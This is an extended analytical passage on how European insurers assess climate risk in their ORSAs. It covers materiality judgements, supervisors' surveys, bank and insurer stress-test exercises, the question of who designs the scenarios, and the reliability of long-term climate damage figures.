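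The legal expenses insurer has short contracts, no property business and investments that are barely exposed. Any one of these alone would be weak evidence that climate risk is immaterial. The small coastal mutual also sells one-year policies, and a life insurer with no property business may hold long bonds issued by power companies. Article 45a refers to "any material exposure", so an insurer must use the scenarios unless it can rule out every kind of material climate risk. The legal expenses insurer should also check where its customers work. If most of them belonged to a coal miners' union, it could lose much of its market in a fast transition.

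A convenient finding that climate risk is immaterial usually depends on something the insurer hasn't examined or can't control, such as its current reinsurance. Insurers' treatment of transition risk in their 2019 ORSAs is another example. Supervisors found no explicit assessment of insurers' exposure to that risk in the qualitative analyses, yet many insurers wrote at length about what they were doing to reduce it, such as refusing to invest in coal. A coal exclusion may be sensible, but an insurer that has never measured its exposure can't know whether coal was the main part of it. It might still hold investments in airlines and steelmakers, and mortgages on badly insulated houses.

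Scoring systems can also hide distant risks. Some insurers scored each risk low, medium or high for probability and impact, and recorded how many years away it was. Ranking risks this way is reasonable for deciding what to work on this year, but if the insurer uses the same ranking to judge materiality, a severe loss expected in the 2040s may not reach the top of the list until it is too late to respond cheaply.

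Missing data create the most awkward cases. If an insurer treats a risk it could not measure as a small one, the outcome is the same as if it had found no material risk. An honest insurer can make this mistake, because risk managers are used to leaving out what they cannot support with numbers.

### What the German and Dutch supervisors found

BaFin staff surveyed insurers and smaller banks about physical risk (Auert-Bohlander, Buck and Wienstroer, 2025, *Considerable room for improvement*). Most of the insurers included physical risk in their materiality analyses, and half of them thought it substantially influenced the types of risk that were material for them, compared with only 10 per cent of the banks.

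Half is a low share for this group, because BaFin had deliberately chosen companies that natural disasters could hit hard, such as industrial insurers whose customers depend on river transport. More than half of the companies, including banks, also said that climate-related factors had already changed their market. Auert-Bohlander and colleagues suggested that the companies might have given low ratings either because they really were little affected or because they lacked reliable data. Sixty per cent of the insurers called data availability a problem, and some had no models for droughts or forest fires.

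The survey still can't show how many insurers wrongly called climate risk immaterial. BaFin did not intend the sample to be representative. An insurer could also have answered no because storms were already one of its largest risks and it expected warming to add little. Auert-Bohlander and colleagues did not report how many insurers had declared climate risk immaterial in their ORSAs, or judge the insurers' reasons.

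Another BaFin survey, of insurers and pension funds, showed a similar gap between general and specific answers. Ninety-three per cent expected sustainability risks to affect their market or investment risk, and 88 per cent expected consequences for their reputation, but far fewer rated the effects as material. These answers may be consistent, since a respondent can expect an effect but judge it too small to be material.

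According to BaFin's *Fine-tuning climate scenarios* (2023), only 25 per cent of German insurers were using climate stress tests or scenario analyses at the end of 2021. Most insurers that judged climate risk immaterial at that time therefore can't have based that judgement on either method, though they may have been right.

DNB, the Dutch central bank and insurance supervisor, expects insurers to include a relevant scenario in the ORSA if physical or transition risks are material, as EIOPA does. Pension Policy International's *Dutch central bank reviews climate and nature risk to pensions and insurance* quotes DNB as saying that financial institutions' integration of climate and nature risks was "not yet consistent across the sector".

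EIOPA reported in its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) that countries with comparable exposures had also reached different conclusions about materiality. It thought the reason might be different thresholds, methods or levels of ambition. In the simpler insurer's case, for example, two companies with identical portfolios could honestly report €10 million and €3 million.

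### Making the judgement harder to abuse

The lightest remedy is a duty to explain why climate risk is immaterial, which EIOPA introduced in 2021. This takes an honest insurer little effort, but an insurer could also meet the duty by repeating "our policies are short and we have reinsurance" every year. EIOPA's draft guidance encouraged insurers to mention how far they had analysed climate risk in earlier years, which would at least make the repetition visible.

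The German supervisor, BaFin, allows a company to conclude that physical risks are irrelevant to it if a cogent assessment supports that conclusion. It expects companies to know where their policyholders' homes, fields and factories are and which hazards threaten them. If a company lacks the data, BaFin wants it to use public sources or make estimates rather than stop the assessment.

Article 45a goes further by requiring the insurer to demonstrate the materiality of its exposure. If supervisors also apply this to findings of immateriality, an insurer will need to give enough detail for someone else to follow its calculation. The simpler insurer would have to state its claims before and after reinsurance, the year, the threshold and what it assumed about the price of cover. The supervisor could then see that reinsurance alone had moved the result from material to immaterial.

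DNB already places a similar burden on firms that don't follow its suggested good practices for climate and nature risks. Its guide to managing these risks, *Gids voor de beheersing van klimaat- en natuurrisico's* (2025), lets firms ignore the practices if they can show DNB, with reasons, that they comply with the law in another way. Such a rule works only if the supervisor is willing to read the reasons and reject poor ones. An insurer can't prove that a distant risk is small, so supervisors will also have to decide how much evidence is enough.

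From 2027 insurers must state publicly whether their exposure to climate risk is material, and they may well care what readers think. In BaFin's survey of insurers and pension funds, 96 per cent gave avoiding reputational damage as a reason for addressing sustainability risks. But this pressure could also lead insurers to declare material exposures they don't have. An insurer that declares no material exposure and then suffers a large flood loss will look careless, while one that declares an exposure it doesn't have risks little beyond the cost of running two scenarios. If nearly every insurer declares a material exposure to be safe, readers will learn little from the statements.

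A fixed threshold would make the answers easier to compare, but only if the authorities also fixed the horizon, the treatment of reinsurance and the level at which insurers add risks together. The result can also depend on whether the threshold is a percentage of own funds or of the SCR. If reinsurers paid half of the simpler insurer's extra claims, the remaining €5 million would be below 5 per cent of its own funds but above the €4 million that is 5 per cent of its SCR. Insurers just above the threshold could save money by adjusting their assumptions until the risk fell below it.

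Insurance Europe would probably object to a threshold on principle. In its reply on the 2022 guidance, the federation argued that having to justify departures from the guidance would contradict the meaning of an ORSA, which is the company's own analysis. EIOPA reported that some respondents also feared insurers would apply the guidance without thinking about their own risks. Both objections are weaker if falling below the threshold does not by itself make a risk immaterial. Supervisors could treat any risk above 5 per cent of own funds before reinsurance as material, and still expect an insurer below that level to show why the risk would not matter to its board.

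The remaining option is to run a simple scenario before judging materiality, which deals with the circularity directly and need not be expensive. Suppose half of the simpler insurer's €20 million of yearly flood and storm claims comes from floods in Germany. With the Climate Impact Explorer's increases for Germany in 2040, those claims would rise by €3.2 million in the cooler scenario and €7.8 million in the hotter one, making the flood risk immaterial in the first and material in the second. An insurer that ran only one scenario could pick the one that gave the answer it wanted, so it should run both and use the worse result for each risk. For its investments, the worse result will often come from the cooler scenario.

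National averages are too crude to set a flood premium, but they can show that a risk needs a closer look. They are less reliable for ruling a risk out, especially if the insurer's customers live close together. The directive also limits how far supervisors can take this approach, because it exempts small and non-complex insurers from specifying scenarios. A supervisor could still ask the coastal mutual what it assumed about future floods, since the mutual can't have judged its exposure without assuming something.

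## What did insurers do once they were asked?

Most of Europe's large insurers now include climate scenarios in their ORSAs, and many support them with figures. There is much less evidence that the results have changed what insurers sell or invest in. An insurer can write a poor analysis to satisfy its supervisor, or a good one that its board reads but doesn't act on, so counting the ORSAs that contain scenarios doesn't show whether the analysis is good or has affected decisions.

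### How many insurers now use scenarios

In 2024 EIOPA examined how insurers had responded to its opinion, and on 23 July 2025 it reported "a clear and very positive shift". Most of the insurers it examined used climate scenarios in the ORSA and considered both physical and transition risk. Many had moved from describing these risks to calculating them. Many took their scenarios from international bodies such as the NGFS, while others made assumptions to fit their own circumstances.

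It is tempting to compare this with the 2019 ORSAs, of which at most 13 per cent referred to climate scenarios. But EIOPA looked at different groups of insurers:

| | ORSAs from 2019 | Exercise in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the market | Over 80% | About 85% |
| Share of all insurers | About 75% | About 26% |
| Insurers using climate scenarios | At most 13% | "Most" |

The later exercise covered about the same share of the market with roughly a third as many companies, so it mainly studied large insurers. These have bigger risk teams and were probably the most likely to have tried scenarios early. The 2019 sample included three quarters of insurers, and the 13 per cent of them that used scenarios made up just under 10 per cent of all insurers. If all these early users were among the 26 per cent that EIOPA examined in 2024, about three in eight of that group were already using scenarios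 in 2019. The real increase could therefore be from three in eight to a little over half, or it could be much larger, because EIOPA did not say how many insurers "most" meant.

The exercise provides little evidence about small insurers, and EIOPA acknowledged that it might need to do further work on them. If no insurers outside the exercise used scenarios, the share of all European insurers using them could be little more than 13 per cent. That figure is surely too low, but the published findings don't rule it out.

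EIOPA was also judging the success of its own policy, and its wording varied. In the news item accompanying the statement, EIOPA (2025) wrote that most insurers now included climate "risk assessments", which need not contain a scenario. The same ambiguity had inflated the 13 per cent figure.

### How good the analysis is

The 2019 analyses varied widely in quality. One insurer used a high-emissions pathway and, in its scenario, raised its flood losses by 38 per cent, its coastal flood losses by 82 per cent and its loss ratio in some property business by 50 per cent. Others assumed a general fall in share prices that they had not adapted to climate risk. A board could use the first analysis to ask which properties would flood, but would learn from the others only that the insurer would lose money on its shares if prices fell.

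According to EIOPA, the quality and depth of the analyses have improved since then. Besides the unexplained differences in materiality findings, it saw wide variation in the scenario analyses. It told national supervisors to follow this up, although they were at different stages in learning how to review the work.

Poor data were among the problems insurers mentioned most often. Many could not get reliable, detailed information about their exposures, so some used simpler methods or qualitative assumptions. EIOPA has tried to help with free tools. In its September 2025 article on simplification, it described an application that makes the open-source catastrophe model CLIMADA easier to use. Such a tool can reduce the cost of modelling, but insurers still need to know where their customers' buildings are.

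Better data would not fully solve the time-horizon problem. Many insurers still found it difficult to look beyond the usual ORSA period, partly because the results didn't fit their business plans, the same obstacle insurers had described in 2019. A company can add climate scenarios to a three-year assessment fairly quickly, but getting managers to use results for 2050 is harder when their other figures all stop after three years.

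### Whether it changes decisions

EIOPA found that a growing number of insurers linked their climate assessments to "defined management actions", and that the assessments' findings increasingly influenced strategy. It did not say how many insurers had done this or what the actions were. They could range from no longer covering new homes on a flood plain to discussing the subject again the following year.

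Even a substantial action may not have resulted from the analysis. Many insurers, for example, already had a policy against coal investments in 2019. If one of them now lists that policy beside a carbon-price scenario in its ORSA, the policy looks like a response to the scenario even though the insurer adopted it first.

A scenario is more likely to matter when the board still has a choice to make. One insurer in the 2019 review examined how a new product launch would fare if a newly elected government quickly banned diesel engines in major cities. The insurer could delay the launch or change the product if the result was bad.

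Capital planning is a more demanding test because an insurer that wants more capital in response to a climate scenario has to hold it voluntarily, for example by paying a smaller dividend. EIOPA found that insurers in parts of the market still took limited account of climate risk in capital planning and strategic decisions.

Outsiders can't check much of this because ORSA reports are confidential and insurers' public documents give little detail. For the 2021 opinion, supervisors in 23 countries also looked at the solvency reports, annual reports and other documents of 820 insurers. EIOPA reported that at most 10 per cent of these referred to climate scenarios. Where the documents described a climate risk analysis, it was purely qualitative in 79 per cent of cases. One of Europe's largest insurance groups went much further than the rest. It used scenarios running to 2040, with warming of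 up to 4°C, and estimated what it could lose on energy companies whose assets became worthless. But EIOPA's summary mentions no investment that the group sold as a result.

Even the public statements due from 2027 need not show whether a scenario prompted an insurer to act. From a survey in Germany, Auert-Bohlander and colleagues concluded that companies were still far from fully integrating physical climate risks into their risk management.

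A risk assessment can be useful even if it doesn't change an insurer's decisions. EIOPA and other European authorities analysed the EU's plan to cut emissions by 55 per cent by 2030 and found that transition risks alone were unlikely to threaten financial stability, though losses grew when they added a wider economic shock. An insurer that reached a similar conclusion about its own investments might be right to keep them, and nobody could tell from its portfolio that its board had learned anything.

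### What happened at banks

The evidence on banks is better. Only some took part in supervisors' climate exercises, so researchers can compare how participants and other banks lent before and afterwards.

The French supervisor ran a pilot climate exercise from July 2020 to April 2021. Nine banking groups and 15 insurance groups took part, according to Carbone 4's *Climate Stress Tests*. *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examines the banks' syndicated loans, which several lenders make jointly. It finds that after the exercise, participating banks increased their lending to high emitters by 38 per cent and charged them about 0.16 percentage points more in interest, or an extra €160,000 a year on a €100 million loan.

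The French banks could not fail the pilot, and it had no effect on their capital requirements. Fuchs and colleagues argued that the banks used what they learned from it. Participating banks discussed climate scenarios more often in their calls with investors and were more likely than other banks to lend to high emitters for green purposes. Their high-emitting borrowers were also more likely to set targets for cutting emissions, but total emissions did not fall.

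By contrast, after the European Central Bank (ECB) tested the euro area's large banks in 2022, participants cut credit to emission-intensive industries compared with banks that had not taken part (Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco, 2025, *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests*). Only the banks that performed best in the test made significant cuts. These banks were already better at managing climate risk, so they might have reduced this lending even without the test.

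de Bandt, Nefzi and Werner (2026), in *Stress Testing European Banks' Transition Risk and Lending Behavior*, examined more than two million observations on new loans. On average, the ECB's exercise barely changed how much extra carbon-intensive borrowers paid. Behind that average, banks shifted new credit towards their cleaner existing customers and charged carbon-intensive new customers somewhat more. When de Bandt and colleagues allowed for the earlier French exercise, the shift between existing customers almost disappeared and the effect on pricing became smaller. They also had to estimate borrowers' emissions, so even these modest effects are uncertain.

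Banks also differed in ways the averages don't show. *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks* (Bischof, Giese and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 European banks that underwent climate stress tests with 175 that did not. The tested banks added about 12 of a possible 35 items to their climate disclosures, twice as many as the other banks. About half of the tested banks accounted for the difference, and these tended to have already shown a commitment to climate issues or faced pressure from investors and customers.

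Bischof and colleagues found no average effect on lending. The banks that had become more open reduced long-term lending to the borrowers most exposed to the transition, while the other tested banks increased their long-term lending overall. Some of the risk may have moved to less careful lenders. The same could happen with insurers' investments if one insurer sells an oil company's bonds to another with a weaker climate assessment.

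These studies disagree about whether banks lent more or less to polluters, perhaps because they cover different exercises and kinds of loan. They still make it plausible that an exercise without capital charges can influence some firms' decisions, which is encouraging for the ORSA. But the banks were under more pressure than an insurer that writes its own scenario for a supervisor with little experience of the subject. The banks' supervisors organised the exercises and examined the results, and the ECB had warned banks that they could face penalty payments if they persistently failed to meet its expectations on climate risk.

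De Bandt and colleagues found that banks which made their own detailed projections did not react noticeably more than those which completed only the lighter parts of the ECB test, so banks may not need elaborate models to respond. If the same is true of insurers, EIOPA lost little by letting beginners start with a largely qualitative analysis, provided that supervisors read it closely.

The evidence from banks applies best to insurers' investments and probably less well to flood cover or reinsurance, because the exercises focused on transition risk. Researchers could test this by comparing the French insurers that joined the pilot with those that did not.

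### How much of the change did EIOPA cause?

EIOPA addressed its opinion to every country's supervisors at once, so there is no comparison group of European insurers who weren't asked. Some insurers would have used scenarios anyway. In their 2019 ORSAs, a number said they were already working on quantitative scenarios or intended to.

Disclosure rules are the most obvious alternative explanation. EIOPA took its two scenarios from the European Commission's 2019 reporting guidelines. The law behind those guidelines covered large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, and insurers of that kind dominated EIOPA's 2024 exercise. An insurer that uses the two scenarios today might have adopted them for disclosure or for its own risk assessment.

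Insurers now often use the same scenarios in their ORSA and their sustainability reports. PwC's *Aktuelle CSRD-Berichterstattung* reviewed how 24 insurers reported on climate risk under the EU's newer sustainability reporting rules. Most said they used the scenarios from their ORSA. The two sets of rules together may well have more effect than either would have had alone, because an insurer that has paid for a scenario once can reuse it at little cost.

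The "Bernd" floods in Germany also came three months after EIOPA published the opinion. BaFin then surveyed 176 insurers with natural catastrophe business about their prices and reinsurance, and examined how they treated these risks in the ORSA. Insurers that had just paid large flood claims had reason to take flooding seriously even without EIOPA's opinion. But floods give an insurer no reason to analyse transition risks such as a carbon price, and most insurers in the 2024 exercise covered transition risk too.

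Investor pressure could explain an interest in transition risk, at least among listed groups, but it is a weaker explanation for mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders. Bischof and colleagues found that banks already facing market pressure responded more strongly to the tests, which suggests that pressure from supervisors and pressure from investors may reinforce each other.

The timing in Germany suggests that supervisors influenced what insurers did. Few German insurers were using climate scenarios at the end of 2021. In June 2022, Koch, a risk manager at the reinsurer Deutsche Rückversicherung, told a meeting of reinsurance specialists that insurers were due to consider climate scenarios in the ORSA report for the first time that year, and that BaFin had repeatedly raised the subject (Koch 2022, *Accounting for climate-change scenarios in the ORSA*). This is one practitioner's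 account from one country, but BaFin was doing what EIOPA had asked of national supervisors. By August 2022 insurers also had to comply with binding EU rules on sustainability risks in risk management, so what EIOPA found in 2024 can't be attributed to its opinion alone.

The opinion was probably the main reason so many scenarios appeared in ORSAs within a few years. Large insurers might well have produced similar scenarios for their public reports without it, though later or less thoroughly. Any change in investments or insurance cover is much harder to attribute to the opinion, because there is so little evidence of what insurers changed.

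The directive's exemption for small and non-complex insurers may provide a better test from 2027, because the older disclosure rules did not cover many of them either. If exempt insurers that now use scenarios stop using them, they were probably using them mainly for their supervisors.

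## Who should design the scenarios, the supervisor or the insurer?

A supervisor can write one climate scenario for all insurers or let each insurer write its own. With a common scenario, the supervisor can compare insurers, add up their losses and notice when they all plan to limit those losses in the same way. An insurer's own scenario can fit its business more closely, and its board is more likely to use it. The EU has mostly left the design of ORSA scenarios to insurers. The British and French supervisors have also run common exercises and found problems that an insurer could hardly have found alone.

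### Why separate scenarios don't add up

Suppose ten insurers each cover 10,000 homes in the same river valley. Each writes its own scenario, finds that flood claims will rise and plans to drop the 3,000 homes most at risk, assuming that those customers will find another insurer. Any one of these plans could work alone, but together they would leave 30,000 households looking for cover that none of the ten intends to sell. A supervisor who read the ten ORSA reports one at a time might see nothing wrong with any of them.

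Losses are just as hard to combine. If one insurer assumes a carbon price of €50 a tonne and reports a small loss, while another assumes €250 and reports a large one, the supervisor can't tell whether the second has riskier investments or only used a harsher scenario. The sum of the two losses doesn't correspond to any single scenario. Supervisors therefore need common assumptions to reach conclusions about the whole financial system, such as the European authorities' finding that the EU's 2030 emissions plan was unlikely to threaten stability by itself.

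### The Bank of England's three futures

In June 2021 the Bank of England gave the largest British banks and insurers three scenarios, each covering 30 years. It adapted them from those of the NGFS. The life insurers that took part held about 65 per cent of the British market, and the general insurers about 60 per cent. These figures come from the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022):

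| | Early action | Late action | No additional action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in the UK and EU | Rises from about $30 a tonne to just under $900 in 2050 | Stays at $30 until 2030, then climbs to over $1,000 in 2050 | Does not rise |
| Warming by 2050 | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Fall in the value of insurers' investments | 8% | 11% | 15% |

The falls are relative to a world in which climate change does no further damage. Insurers had to assume that their investments and policies stayed as they were in late 2020, which makes the results easier to interpret but probably overstates the losses. For the hottest scenario, the Bank of England moved conditions that might arise between 2050 and 2080 into the 30-year period.

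In that scenario, British general insurers expected their average yearly losses to rise by about 50 per cent, and international general insurers expected a rise of about 70 per cent. Life insurers' investments lost about £200 billion. Policyholders or other parts of the balance sheet would absorb around 90 per cent of that, so the effect on the insurers' own solvency looked manageable.

The Bank of England also asked the firms how they would respond. General insurers planned to raise their prices as floods grew worse, and their answers implied that about 7 per cent of the households they covered could end up uninsured. Most banks assumed that insurance would pay for part of the extra damage to their corporate borrowers. Each assumption is reasonable for the firm making it, but the banks were relying on cover that insurers expected to make more expensive or harder to get. An insurer would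 not learn this from its own ORSA, because it doesn't know what its customers' banks assume.

In a separate part of the exercise, general insurers examined seven hypothetical lawsuits, including one in which investors sue an asset manager's directors for understating climate risk. Large global companies often insure their directors for more than £100 million, but they spread the cover over many insurers, each of which typically takes on between £2 million and £7.5 million. A successful lawsuit is therefore a modest claim for any one insurer. The Bank of England could see the same claim reaching many insurers at once, and counted about 8,500 such policies among the participating insurers.

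In February 2022 the Bank of England sent the firms a second round of questions, in which they had to assume that their competitors were acting the same way. Banks then recognised that they might not be able to stop lending to smaller companies without bankrupting them, because no other lender would step in. Firms also expected to earn less from green investments if everyone wanted them. When the Bank told general insurers to assume their losses had doubled, they said they would buy more reinsurance and charge customers more. They probably could not all buy more reinsurance in the same bad year.

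### The French exercises and the reinsurance assumption

The French supervisor, the ACPR, had started earlier, with a pilot in 2020–21. The insurance groups that took part accounted for about 75 per cent of French insurers' total balance sheet (ACPR, 2023). Insurers could adapt their business over the pilot's 30-year horizon, and the ACPR did not try to estimate the effect on their solvency. It did estimate this in a second exercise in 2023–24, which was for insurers only. Participation was voluntary, but the exercise covered almost 90 per cent of the market, according to the ACPR's *Climate stress-test* (2024).

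The second exercise included a five-year scenario in which France suffers severe droughts in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 a storm over the dry ground in the south floods the river Durance and breaks a dam in the Alps. Investors conclude that governments will now act on emissions, and the value of carbon-intensive companies collapses. According to the ACPR's *Main results of the climate exercise for the insurance sector* (2024), natural disaster claims in 2025 reached €6 billion, compared with €2.5 billion in a baseline without the shocks. Own funds that year were €67 billion, or 28 per cent, lower than in the baseline. The insurers' solvency ratio fell from 230 per cent at the end of 2022 to 170 per cent at the end of 2027, mostly because of the financial shock.

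The insurers would therefore survive, on average, even though the ACPR had not allowed them to change anything in response. Their reinsurers would do less well, paying €357 in claims for every €100 of premium in the year of the dam failure, after paying €286 and €320 in two earlier years. Throughout, the insurers still passed about 60 per cent of their natural disaster premiums to reinsurers, as if reinsurance would continue as before.

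The assumption is harder to defend over the long term. In two further scenarios, which ran to 2050, insurers could raise premiums, move to safer areas, rewrite their policies or change their reinsurance. Natural disaster claims rose by 105 per cent between 2022 and 2050. The ACPR attributed about half of the increase to physical risk and the rest mainly to inflation and rising property values. Nearly all the insurers left their reinsurance as it was. The consequences for reinsurers appear when the answers are added together:

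| Year | Claims paid by reinsurers for every €100 of premium |
|---|---|
| 2025 | €83 |
| 2030 | €96 |
| 2035 | €100 |
| 2040 | €104 |
| 2050 | €112 |

Reinsurers also have running costs, so they would start to lose money on this business before 2035. A global reinsurer might accept poor results in France while it earned more elsewhere, but probably not for fifteen years. The insurers were in effect counting on others to sell them protection at a loss. A single insurer can hope that its reinsurer will recover the loss from other customers, but this became much less plausible once the ACPR had combined the figures of 11 insurers.

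The exercise produced weaker evidence about withdrawal from dangerous areas. The ACPR set a limit on premiums relative to the value of the insured property, and asked insurers how many policies would exceed it in each *département*. Of the 15 insurers concerned, two reported a noticeable number of cancellations, six reported few or none, and the other seven found the calculation too complex. The highest cancellation rate for 2050 was 7.15 per cent, in Côtes-d'Armor on the north coast of Brittany. The ACPR saw no mass withdrawal, because the two insurers' total number of policies in the worst-affected areas stayed stable and a customer whom one insurer drops may find another.

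The insurers' written answers are less reassuring. Of the thirteen that answered a questionnaire, six said they already refused some heavily exposed risks, and six said they did not expect climate change to make any areas uninsurable. The ACPR thought these answers might contradict each other. They are consistent if each insurer expects its competitors to accept the customers it turns away, which is the mistake in the river valley example.

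### Same scenario, different answers

Insurers' results can be hard to compare even when they all use the same scenario. When several firms in the British exercise assessed the same corporate borrower in the same scenario, the highest loss estimates were on average about ten times the lowest. The firms disagreed, among other things, about whether the borrower would carry out its plans to cut emissions. Many general insurers could not fit the prescribed rainfall and other physical conditions into their models. Those that came closest to doing so usually reported much larger losses, so a low figure could reflect either low risk or a poor model. Bank of England staff calculated that the increase in yearly losses on British policies could be up to four times what the insurers had submitted.

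As their starting point, some French insurers used their actual claims for 2022, a year of historic drought, while others used a figure for a more typical year. As a result, seven projected higher claims in 2025 than in 2022 and ten projected lower ones. Only two could report coastal flooding separately. If the insurers had designed their own scenarios, their results would have differed at least as much, but the ACPR would have found it harder to see why.

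A scenario written by a supervisor can also fail to engage the people who work on it. British firms mostly answered all three scenarios with the climate plans they had already published. French insurers hardly moved any investments, though they were free to do so, and some said this was because the scenarios ran to 2050 while their own plans covered only three to five years. The ACPR also thought that even the more disruptive of its long-term scenarios, in which investments ended up only 3.5 per cent below the baseline, was too mild to make anyone change strategy. A scenario that is too mild may mislead most of the market if it comes from a supervisor, rather than just the board of the insurer that wrote it.

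Boards still pay attention to some of what a supervisor gives them. The French banks in the 2020–21 pilot changed their lending afterwards. The Bank of England thought its exercise had prompted firms to improve their risk management. Only about half of the insurers taking part had climate scenarios in their ORSA at the time.

Common exercises are also slow. The ACPR began preparing its second exercise in late 2021 and published the results in May 2024. By the time insurers submitted their final answers in January 2024, the first year of the five-year scenario was already over. In December 2023 the French government had raised the compulsory natural disaster surcharge on premiums from 12 to 20 per cent, starting in 2025. The decision came too late for the exercise to include it, whereas an insurer could have quickly updated the figure in its own ORSA.

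### The case for keeping the assessment the insurer's own

The dispute over EIOPA's 2022 guidance was partly about who should decide. Insurance Europe feared that the optional examples would become a de facto standard. In its response to EIOPA's draft opinion of October 2020, it had already wanted each insurer to decide for itself whether to do forward-looking climate analysis.

Lowet (2022), a consultant and lobbyist on EU affairs, added a legal objection in *Preserving the full meaning of the O in the ORSA*. The European Commission had proposed Article 45a only the year before. She reasoned that if insurers needed a new article to oblige them to analyse long-term climate scenarios, they had no such obligation yet, and EIOPA had put "the cart before the horse". Supervisors did not have to comply with the guidance or explain why they didn't, as they must with formal guidelines, and EIOPA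 itself said it was not a tool for aligning supervision. She noted that international insurance supervisors issue similar papers, but to explain existing standards.

She is right that the guidance could not bind anyone, and EIOPA accepted this. But insurers were not free to ignore climate change, because Solvency II already required them to assess every material risk. A legislator can add an article to make an existing duty more specific. In any case, the objection about timing will no longer hold once Article 45a begins to apply in January 2027.

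The more lasting argument in Lowet's article is one she quoted from the IRSG, EIOPA's own stakeholder group. The group argued that insurers should be free to define their own scenarios because a company steers its business by its own view of its risks. It thought relying on one or two scenarios was unwise, since climate change interacts with technology, politics and the economy in countless ways. An insurer given a general scenario would still have the "intimidating task" of converting it into the specific factors that drive its losses.

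The French results support the last point. In 2050 the ratio of natural disaster claims to premiums was 22 per cent higher than in the baseline across mainland France. In Finistère, at the western tip of Brittany, it was 112 per cent higher, and in Sarthe, further inland, it was 17 per cent lower. A mutual that insured only homes in Finistère would learn very little from the national figure. However, a supervisor's scenario can be detailed if somebody pays for the work. The ACPR could report these differences because it had supplied insurers with projections for each *département*.

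The argument about infinite variables is weaker. It applies equally to the one or two scenarios that an insurer writes for itself, and an insurer is more likely than a supervisor to leave out the combination that would embarrass it. But an insurer knows its own plans better than a supervisor does. No supervisor could have invented the scenario in which a new government bans diesel engines just as a particular company launches a product.

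In August 2022 EIOPA responded to the fear of a de facto standard. It agreed that a diversity of approaches was important and called flexibility a key principle "in this early stage", which leaves room for less flexibility later. In 2025 EIOPA again denied wanting a one-size-fits-all approach, but said one aim of the guidance was to make insurers' reports comparable. Insurers can't produce comparable reports if they have complete freedom of method, so EIOPA will have to give up some flexibility or some comparability.

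The fear that the guidance would become a de facto standard looks exaggerated so far. In 2024, two years after the guidance, EIOPA still found wide variation in insurers' scenarios. If a de facto standard is emerging, it is probably the NGFS scenarios, which many insurers, the Bank of England and the ACPR all used as their starting point. Any weakness in those scenarios could then spread through ORSAs that look independent of each other.

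### Designs that share the work

Article 45a sets two temperature ranges and leaves the rest of the scenario design to the insurer. An insurer can no longer examine only the temperatures that are favourable to it, but it can still write about its own customers and investments. Supervisors can't add the results together, however, because two insurers may use the same temperature but make different assumptions about carbon prices, reinsurance and the scenario's end year. An insurer can also choose mild assumptions within each range.

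In the French exercise, a state-owned reinsurer, CCR, instead calculated how much drought and flood losses would grow in each *département*, based on each insurer's exposures. Insurers applied the results to their own accounts, or used their own models if they preferred. Providing these results removes much of the cost of modelling, and insurers can no longer object that no data exist. It would probably help small insurers most. However, an error by CCR would affect the figures of every insurer that used its results. The ACPR also used the same path for temperature and disasters in both long-term scenarios, which it designed around keeping warming below 2°C in 2050. An insurer that copied them into its ORSA would probably still need a scenario with more warming to satisfy Article 45a.

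Insurers also influenced the French design. The ACPR held six meetings with the industry in 2022, and added the five-year scenario partly because insurers wanted one that matched their planning. The IRSG had asked EIOPA for such a forum. Involving insurers should make their boards more willing to use the results, although insurers that help design their own test have a reason to keep it easy.

In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, regulates how firms use scenarios more than what the scenarios contain. It replaced its 2019 climate guidance in 2025. According to Mitiga Solutions' *PRA 2025 and beyond* (2025), the PRA expects firms to justify their scenarios, to be open about uncertainty and to use the results when they plan their capital. Boards must be able to show that they oversee the work. Mitiga sells climate data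 to these firms, so it benefits if the expectations sound demanding.

The PRA's approach also includes reverse stress tests, which start from the firm's own failure. These are a good remedy for scenarios that are too mild, because the firm has to make the scenario severe enough to cause that failure. Mitiga Solutions adds that the PRA looks at exposure more than size, so a small firm with a concentrated portfolio may have to do more than a large, diversified one. The small coastal mutual that is exempt from scenario analysis under the EU directive would probably have to do it in Britain. But if every firm starts from its own failure, the results are even harder to add together than under Article 45a. A board can also record a lively discussion of the results in its minutes without changing anything.

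The second round of the British exercise deals best with firms' assumption that somebody else will provide the cover, credit or reinsurance. After firms give their first answers, the supervisor makes them answer again, assuming that every other firm is responding the same way. This is expensive, however, and the Bank of England tried it only with the largest firms.

EU supervisors could get some of the same benefit from the ORSA without writing any scenarios. Each insurer with material exposure could state, in a common format, how much reinsurance it expects to buy in its scenarios, at what price, and in which areas it would stop selling policies. Supervisors could then roughly compare the insurers' planned responses, though still not their losses. If forty insurers all expected to buy more reinsurance at today's price, their supervisor could tell them so before they wrote the next assessment,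 which Article 45a requires within three years.

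## Are long-term climate numbers falsely precise?

Many long-term climate figures are falsely precise, meaning that they imply more knowledge than anyone has. A single percentage for the damage that warming will do by 2050 is nearly always an example. In November 2024 the NGFS, whose scenarios many insurers use, roughly tripled its estimates of that damage, mainly because it adopted a new formula. The scientists who developed the formula withdrew their study in December 2025.

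Critics agree that long-term climate figures deserve less trust, but for incompatible reasons. Some think the figures hide a catastrophe, some think they exaggerate a minor financial risk, and others doubt that anyone can calculate them at all.

### How a new formula tripled the losses

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature* on 17 April 2024. They compared past economic growth with temperature and rainfall in regions within countries, estimated how long growth stayed lower after a change in the weather, and applied the result to the future climate. They concluded that world output would be 19 per cent lower by mid-century than without further climate change, and about 62 per cent lower by 2100 with high emissions. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*,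 one of the journal's anonymous reviewers found the results hard to believe because they seemed too large for damage that fades over time, but later approved the paper.

The NGFS used the study for the damage function, which converts warming into lost output, in the fifth edition of its long-term scenarios. NGFS (2024) gave these losses of world output in 2050:

| Scenario | Fourth edition, 2023 | Fifth edition, 2024 |
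|---|---|---|
| Net zero emissions by 2050 | 2% | 7% |
| Current policies only | 5% | 15% |

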